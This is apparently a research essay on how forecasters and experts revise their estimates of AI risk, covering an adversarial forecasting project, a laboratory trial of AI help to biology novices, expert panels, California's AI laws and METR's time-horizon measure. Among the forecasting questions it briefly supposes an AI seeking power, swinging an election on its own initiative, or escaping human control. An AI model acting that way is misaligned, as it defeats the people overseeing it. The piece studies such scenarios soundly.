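The skeptics mostly agreed about what the alarming result would mean, and only one doubted that the abilities were likely to be dangerous. The concerned were more divided. Some would become more worried because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem by 2030. An alarming evaluation could therefore raise one concerned person's estimate of the risk and lower another's, even if both fully trusted the evaluator.

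### Why the two sides need different evidence

Each group expected to learn the most if people it already trusted changed their minds. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most valuable to the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would by then put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say their estimates had halved. Most skeptics would not change their estimates at all if the researchers said this, so the question was more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it. The concerned gave some weight to superforecasters, but less than the skeptics did.

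Participants likely assumed that if people whose reasoning they respect had changed their minds by 2030, persuasive new evidence had probably appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply planning to defer to their friends. In that case, an evaluation would more easily persuade skeptics once a few respected skeptics had accepted it.

The other leading questions reflected each side's arguments. Skeptics doubted that AI would seek power by default and thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, so they would learn a good deal from the arrival of a technology capable of causing extinction, an AI that swung an election on its own initiative, or a developer that had to shut down a power-seeking system. The concerned already expected AI to become very powerful and wanted to know whether anyone could control it. If most experts agreed on a theoretical solution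 to the alignment problem, the median forecast among the concerned would fall to 2 percent, while the median among skeptics would stay at 0.1 percent.

Several familiar subjects of debate turned out to be poor cruxes. Whether a US law would require tests before deployment, and whether US economic growth would average at least 4 percent until 2030, were questions of no value to the median member of either group. Whether an AI would solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics had no value to the median skeptic and very little to the median concerned participant. Participants also disagreed about what much faster growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten said the risk would increase if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, eight said it would decrease, and four said it would not change. Some thought such growth would show that people can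 control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that popular questions are often uninformative. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters what would change their minds, then wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Only eight superforecasters rated the questions, so the ratio is uncertain. As in the earlier project, the superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, such as AI causing large numbers of deaths while authorities failed to respond effectively. The experts were more interested than the superforecasters in evidence about alignment.

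### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed more about whether AI would end civilization this century than about whether it would ever do great harm. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
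|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100 percent. The gap between the groups narrows partly because of the choice of outcomes, not just the longer period. For outcomes by 2100, the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the skeptics' for an existential catastrophe, but less than five times theirs for the wider set. Over the thousand years, the totals were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

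Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work. The skeptics expected the consequences to take much longer. They thought that AI would struggle with physical tasks, that businesses would adopt it slowly, and that people might decide not to use the most powerful systems. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned.

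Some skeptics also found their own low estimates alarming. One said that a 1 percent risk was high. Another thought a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. These are individual remarks, not a survey of policy views, but they show that two people can support the same policy even when their probability estimates differ widely.

### What happened to the 2022 forecasts

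The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 tournament questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Four were about AI progress. Three asked how well AI would do on standard tests, and the fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what occurred.

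| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is moderate evidence that the experts better understood the pace of AI progress. The four results are not independent evidence, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them.

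Experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters over the whole set of questions. Experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. A general expectation of rapid technological progress would have produced good forecasts about AI but bad ones about hydrogen.

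Accuracy on the short-term questions did not correlate with views about long-term risk, so neither camp can claim that the better forecasters share its view of extinction. But this is a weak test of who understands AI, since only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the existing trend.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress don't necessarily mean they should now be much more worried. In 2023 the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe was 0.12 percent whether or not AI learned to write long programs reliably without bugs. A skeptic who saw AI make such progress and didn't become more worried would be consistent with that estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by contrast, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe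 killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. An expert who accepts those figures and learns that progress is rapid should become more worried.

People may not change their minds as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this from 2030, as their questions begin to resolve. An early comparison from the 2023 project is somewhat discouraging. Concerned participants had often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet a few lowered theirs substantially when policymakers began paying attention to AI that spring. Forecasters may be poor judges of what will persuade them, although these participants were easier to persuade than they had expected.

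### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues consider whether the disagreement persisted because the groups misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or had different worldviews.

Rosenberg and colleagues have reasonable evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants described the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side did. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the skeptics summarized the case for worry, they left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This mirrors the skeptics' own main argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Suppose there are five independent steps,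 each with an even chance of going right. If extinction requires all five to go wrong, the risk is about 3 percent, but if survival requires all five to go right, the risk is about 97 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one chapter and "strong" in the conclusion, and the omission supports the more cautious rating.

Different expectations about the years before 2030 seem to explain only a small part of the gap, at least when taken one question at a time. The organizers didn't ask how participants' views would change if several surprising events happened together, which could have a much larger effect. The answers were also unstable. Concerned participants were asked how likely catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters, the second worse than the first. Their median estimate was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question,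 but 17 percent, lower than their starting point, when they spent about an hour on almost the same question.

Long-term expectations explain more of the disagreement, but they partly restate it. Someone who expects AI to overtake humanity in 2450 will naturally think it is unlikely to destroy humanity by 2100. The explanation is more useful when it identifies reasons that researchers could investigate separately, such as how quickly robots will improve or how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals.

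Differences in worldview are a plausible but largely untested explanation for the disagreement. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments, while the concerned thought that past experience was a poor guide to something as new as superhuman AI. One reader objected that if the concerned trust such arguments only about AI, this may be special pleading rather than a worldview. Another replied in effect that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because precedent doesn't support the prediction. The project covered only AI, so it cannot show whether the concerned trust such arguments on other subjects. Researchers could test this by having the same people debate an unrelated subject.

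Limited changes of mind are common in *adversarial collaborations* like this one, in which opponents carry out research together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of the scholars questioned described some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and about 41 percent gave more complicated answers. In the AI project, 11 of the 22 participants moved at least slightly toward the other side.

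### Who took part

With only 11 people in each group, one or two different recruits could have changed many of the results. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new samples from their participants. A few of the concerned group's top questions still ranked high, but much of the skeptics' ranking was mostly noise.

The concerned participants also came largely from one community. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them, and others came through the wider effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. People in such a network often read and discuss the same work, so their 11 estimates are not independent. The project therefore can't show how people worried mainly about discrimination, job loss or military competition would respond to the same evidence. The skeptics were not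 typical opponents of regulation either, because the organizers had chosen them for their low estimates of extinction, the quality of their reasoning and their willingness to collaborate.

Participants also worked under very different conditions from lobbyists. They were paid by the hour, appeared in the report under pseudonyms, and had no bill to defeat or donors to please. Moderators stepped in when discussions became combative. Most political forums are worse places to learn, so the lack of convergence suggests that money and party loyalty are not the only obstacles. But legislators have to decide whether to act on an evaluator's report, which rarely requires them to agree on the probability of extinction by 2100. Most of the skeptics in this project said that a finding of autonomous replication would make them more worried.

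## Biological risk forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

The forecasters in the 2023 project said how future findings would change their minds, but most of their questions won't have answers until about 2030. In biology, AI models outscored virologists on a test of practical knowledge, and within a year a trial found that access to AI gave novices no clear advantage in a real laboratory. Researchers asked the same forecasters to estimate biological risk before and after they learned the trial's result. This is the most direct measurement so far of how an evaluation changes people's beliefs about a danger from AI.

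### A virology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey, released in July 2025, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent.

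The organizers then asked how the estimate would change if AI models gained each of 13 capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The median expert thought the risk would be 1.5 percent if models could do that by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

As with the skeptics in the 2023 project, the low starting estimate limits how likely the alarming result could have seemed. Someone with exactly these two estimates could have given models at most a 20 percent chance of matching the virologists so soon. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's own account, reports that the median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already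 matched the virologists by April 2025. The model also outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's co-authors.

Experts who did as they had predicted would therefore have raised their estimates about fivefold. Some indirect evidence suggests that people in the field did not. When the institute surveyed a different group after the test result was public, the median estimate was again about 0.3 percent, even though the new question covered a slightly wider range of disasters. Some of the new respondents may not have known about the test, or thought it less important than the first group did.

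They may also have been counting on safeguards. In the July survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. An expert who expected these safeguards could therefore take the test result very seriously and still give a low estimate. That estimate would be a reason to support the safeguards.

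### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that directly tested whether AI models help inexperienced people do laboratory work, rather than whether the models can answer questions about it. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the work of building a virus, though the materials were low-risk. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant was in.

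Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have given that group the higher rate.

The trial rules out a very large effect of the kind many people had expected, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. If AI had given each novice a 27 percent chance of success, the median prediction of forecasters surveyed beforehand, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur in about one trial in a million. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, according to Hong and colleagues.

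Other measurements were more favorable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis combining the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, people who are skeptical of the risk and people who are worried about it can both accurately cite the paper in support of their views.

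Participants' beliefs also changed during the trial. Between weeks two and eight, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Judging by the main result, people who could only imagine AI's help seem to have overestimated it more as the work went on. If the same is true of policymakers, those with the least experience using AI for difficult practical work may be the most impressed by its test scores.

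### What the forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before they knew the results. The table shows the median predicted share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
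|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could be partly chance.

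Most forecasters had overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much AI would help. The co-author wrote in a post for METR that people had disagreed strongly about what unaided novices could do, and that measuring this baseline was one of the trial's main benefits. The advocacy coalition framework predicts learning on narrow, quantitative questions like this one. The baseline does not settle how dangerous AI is, but people can no longer simply assume how well novices do without it.

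### How their risk estimates changed

Before the trial's results came out, the forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. About three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

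If people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The downward movement is therefore probably real. Its size is harder to judge. Parry and colleagues give 0.3 percent as the first median for all 77 forecasters, but one of their footnotes implies that this was the median only for the 65 who answered twice, and that the median for all 77 was 0.2 percent. If the footnote is right, leaving out the other 12 changed the median as much as the trial did.

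Taken at face value, a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 percent means that the median forecaster's odds fell by about a third. This is a modest change for such a surprising result, but a larger one would have been hard to justify because the trial bears only on the risk from AI-assisted novices. The forecast covered both accidental and deliberate releases, and trained people can cause either without AI. Forecasters lowered their estimates of what novices could achieve by considerably more than their estimates of an outbreak, as we would expect from both Bayes' rule and the framework.

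The evidence mainly reduced worry, which makes it a counterexample to the idea that people concerned about AI never accept reassuring results. According to the METR post, several people also lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. But Parry and colleagues did not divide the forecasters into worried and skeptical camps, so the overall count doesn't show whether the 26 who lowered their estimates had started out high.

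### Forecasts for a fivefold uplift

The forecasters also estimated what they would consider the outbreak risk to be if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and found a large effect. If 25 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks but only 5 percent of the internet group did, their median estimate would be 0.7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent before. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent.

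All the groups of forecasters agreed that more alarming results implied a higher risk, but they expected the risk to grow more slowly than novices' success. A fivefold increase in that success roughly doubled the median risk estimate, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, secrecy and the intention to do harm, none of which the trial measured. An advocate who cited a fivefold increase to imply that an epidemic was five times more likely would be claiming much more than these forecasters believed.

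The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7 percent in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 predictions ran from 6 to 7.5 percent, a range only slightly wider than the 1.3 points that one additional success adds in a group of 77. The forecasters had apparently moved very close to the observed result, although that result depended on four people and came from models that would be a year out of date by 2026. Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress before, which is another reason to doubt that success rates will rise so slowly.

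### Other reasons the estimates could have changed

The second survey had no comparison group. AI can change a lot in three months, and forecasters may have revised their estimates because of new models, new safeguards or news unrelated to the trial. The 12 people who dropped out may have reacted differently from those who stayed.

The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent in the first survey, and the range was notably narrower in the second. This narrowing is especially hard to interpret because the forecasters also learned what the others had predicted before they answered again. Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial's results and the shared forecasts together led to greater consensus.

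The range of forecasts would narrow somewhat even if everyone responded to the trial in the same way. If each person's odds were multiplied by two-thirds, the range would become roughly 0.003 to 0.67 percent. It would be a third narrower in percentage points, but the upper estimate would still be about 200 times the lower one. The shared forecasts are an obvious possible explanation for any further narrowing. Whatever the trial found, a person at 2 percent who learns that the median is 0.3 percent has a reason to lower their estimate, and a person at 0.005 percent has a reason to raise theirs. Nine people became more worried after a reassuring result, and this could explain some of those changes.

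Another reason to doubt that surprise at the trial explains everything is that the 15 forecasters who had predicted its results most accurately lowered their risk estimates as often as the others did. Six of the 15 did so, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40 percent of each group. The accurate forecasters had less to learn from the trial, so they should have changed their estimates less often if surprise had been the main cause. The comparison is weak, because 15 is a small number and even the accurate group may have expected more help from AI than the trial found. But I think it is enough to make the shared forecasts, or events outside the study, a serious rival explanation.

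Researchers could have separated these causes by randomly assigning the forecasters to three groups. Before answering again, one group would have seen the trial's results, another only the other forecasts, and the third neither. This would have cost little compared with the $1.9 million spent on the trial.

Like the participants in the 2023 project, these forecasters weren't accountable to a coalition, so their responses are weak evidence of how lobbyists would respond. A small change in the estimate wouldn't necessarily affect anyone's policy views either. At the minimum death toll of 100,000, lowering the estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 percent reduces expected deaths in 2028 from 300 to 200, which is unlikely to turn a supporter of mandatory screening into an opponent.

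### A result for each side to cite

The virology test and the trial involved models from the same period, and o3 was among the models that the novices could use. The test suggested that models had crossed a dangerous threshold years earlier than forecast, while the trial suggested that AI had made little practical difference. Expert forecasters had underestimated how soon a model could answer virologists' questions, and then overestimated how much such models would help novices.

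*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which appeared in the same month as the trial's results, gave further support to people worried about biological risk. It tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison.

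Skeptics could point out that an earlier experiment had the same kind of result. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in which 45 people planned a hypothetical biological attack. Teams with AI and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone.

These findings are compatible. A model may be able to produce the right answer, and a novice may be able to get it from the model but still be unable to do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often can't recognize a wrong answer or tell what to ask next. They also found that 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though that would be an easy way to get help with a practical problem. In the computer-based study, novices with AI did worse than the AI alone, so they didn't get the full benefit of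 its ability even when there was no physical work to do.

For the mid-2025 models, the trial should carry more weight than the virology test as evidence about what novices can do. Experts presumably thought a high test score would be alarming because it would be a sign that AI could help people in practice. The trial measured that help directly, so the score now adds less information. An expert who raised their forecast from 0.3 to 1.5 percent because of the test would therefore have good reason to reverse most of that increase after the trial, at least as far as novices are concerned.

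People worried about biological risk can reasonably reply that, as the METR post points out, the trial addressed only one threat, a novice attempting work that would otherwise be out of reach. It did not test whether AI helps teams of experts, who can judge a model's advice and need less of it. The post also warns that trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or with better tools built on the same models. Skeptics may answer that the trial gave participants a well-equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid time, and turned off the models' safety filters, all of which would tend to make AI look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

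Distrust of the source should be less of an obstacle for this trial than for many AI evaluations. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing biological catastrophes. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Readers worried about AI risk might suspect the Forum of wanting reassuring results, and skeptics might suspect Sentinel Bio of wanting alarming ones, but it is hard to suspect both of the same bias. The researchers also registered their main measure of success before the participants began, so nobody could choose it to suit the result.

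### What changed with newer models

By late 2026, the dispute had moved from whether the trial was sound to whether its result still applied. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), describes two readings of the result. Some people took it as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained only through practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 had not been good enough.

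The analysis offers evidence for the second reading. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a planning step that required no manual skill. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step. Only 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had carried out a plan that could not have worked. By the new count, only 29 had a workable plan, and as many as 41 percent of those 29 completed the task.

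Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also answer badly worded questions better, which matters a great deal for novices. These findings weaken the argument that a lack of practical skill will protect the public however good AI becomes, but they do not show that the newer models would produce a large uplift. The 29 people with workable plans may have been more capable than the rest, in which case the 41 percent overstates how much better advice would help the others. The figure also covers only the AI group, whereas uplift depends on the difference between the groups.

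SecureBio had taken a position on the broader question a week earlier, when Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. A skeptic might therefore discount the new analysis somewhat, but RAND's participation makes that harder because its own earlier experiment had found no significant uplift.

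AI has also begun to do work that the trial left to people. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves, and that experts can use them to try many more designs. A trial of novices using chatbots cannot measure how much this adds to the risk. If experts benefit first, repeat trials could still give reassuring results for some time after the danger from trained people has increased.

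The evidence that newer models would help novices more is still indirect. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues described a larger uplift as something future studies could find. Active Site writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it intends to repeat the trial as AI improves. The co-author's post for METR recommends running such trials about twice a year, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the 2025 trial, and its results appeared six months after it ended.

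The forecasters' drop to 0.2 percent therefore reflects what they knew before the new analysis, when the trial seemed to show that most participants had planned correctly but failed at the lab work. Some forecasters might now reverse part of that change, which wouldn't mean they were wrong to make it. Repeating the trial with current models would test both camps better, since the forecasters have already said what result they expect and how much a fivefold uplift would worry them.

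## Expert panels and public debates between opposing camps

The advocacy coalition framework predicts that opponents will learn in professional forums. AI policy has a few venues that come close to such forums: an international scientific panel, a state working group and a statement that two rival teams wrote together. Much of the rest of the debate takes place in essays and podcasts.

### The International AI Safety Report

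Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned a shared review of the science of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each. Some served on an advisory panel with members from some 30 countries, including China, and from international bodies such as the United Nations. The report reviews evidence but does not recommend policies, which keeps the most divisive question out of the discussion. The chair has final responsibility for the text, and contributors do not have to endorse all of it.

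The writers handle dissent by describing it. Contributors agreed that AI's abilities had grown quickly, that fraud and fake sexual images were already doing harm, and that existing safeguards had serious limits. On whether people might lose control of AI, the 2025 edition reports that some experts find this implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Readers learn the range of opinion, but not how many experts hold each view or what would change their minds. Describing dissent this way makes it easier for opponents to take part, since nobody has to concede anything, but it also makes the finished text weak evidence that any of them learned from the others.

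AI has changed faster than the panel can publish. Shortly after the writers finished the first edition, OpenAI announced much higher test scores for its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The panel issued two shorter updates in late 2025. It also lost some political standing when the United States, which has most of the leading developers and had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

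### California's expert report and the move from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's working group was more closely tied to legislation. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and said he wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a group that would produce that analysis. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

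The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended disclosure of developers' safety practices, testing of models by outsiders, legal protection for whistleblowers and state collection of reports of harmful incidents. It also argued that government need not see a harm before acting, just as people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The final version noted that evidence of weapons risks and of problems with controlling AI had grown since the March draft, partly through developers' reports on their own new models. This is one of the few cases in AI policy where a panel recorded that new test results had changed its assessment.

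Wiener then expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require audits or a shutdown capability.

In the framework's terms, Newsom was a policy broker, and the report gave him grounds to sign a bill. The report probably influenced the content of the law more than it influenced opponents' beliefs. The bill had changed enough that someone who opposed SB 1047 for its liability and shutdown rules could support SB 53 without becoming more worried about AI. The coalition against state regulation did not give up either, since the White House was asking Congress for a minimal national standard six months later.

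### A joint statement by rival forecasters

Two publications from April 2025 came to represent opposite expectations about AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which companies automate AI research and soon reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. The two teams debated each other several times. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it without solving alignment.

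In July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams attended a two-day workshop, where they tried to find a strongly held disagreement about the next few years and were surprised that they could not. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had talked with both sides, drafted a statement, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the statement that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

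The teams defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal, and that it would probably not arrive before 2029. On policy, they agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models, that governments needed more technical expertise, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. They still disagreed about whether automating AI research would lead to an explosion of progress or run into outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data. Kapoor and Narayanan also put less weight on alignment because they expected other means of control to keep working.

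The exchange had much of what theory recommends, including an intermediary both sides trusted and a text they had to agree on word by word. But it mostly uncovered agreement that already existed, and the participants' surprise suggests that they learned more about each other than about AI. They also agreed on a forecast that already looks wrong. All of them expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but by the autumn of 2026 it had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

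### METR's time-horizon measure

In the statement, the two sides also disagreed about what tests reveal. Kapoor and Narayanan think most benchmarks measure real work poorly, so a model could outscore any programmer without being able to replace one. The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but thinks it is smaller, and considers some benchmarks, including METR's, important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

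METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and METR uses the time they take as a measure of each task's difficulty. It then estimates how long a task can be, in human time, before a given model fails half of the time. If a task takes people time t and the model's horizon is h, the usual assumption is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

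where b describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50 percent. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed 80 percent of the time on three-hour tasks. The 12 hours refer to how long a person would need, not to how long the model works.

Forecasters like the measure because it has grown regularly enough to extrapolate. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a doubling time of about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.2 years at the slower pace and 2.7 at the faster one. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that growth would be much faster in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August, but reported that this had not happened.

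Critics question both how AI time horizons are measured and what they mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent regardless of how the analysis treated uncertainty in the human times, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

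At 135 days per doubling, that 2.3-fold error shifts a forecast by only about five months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger discrepancy between extrapolations of METR's measure and data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times Google's. A constant factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 22 months, and Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. Because the tasks inside these companies are messier than METR's, the comparison quantifies the objection that Kapoor and Narayanan had made about benchmarks.

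Most of the tasks have also become too easy for the best models. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra also noted that the plausible range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours because so few of the tasks were still hard enough.

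METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer tasks and some that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The measure began as evidence mainly for one camp, but it is now more useful to both because it includes the kind of task the other camp had asked about.

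### How the AI 2027 authors revised their forecasts

The *AI 2027* authors have published forecasts often enough to show what changed their predictions. The table gives median dates for two of them, except in the last row, where both said only that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
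| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
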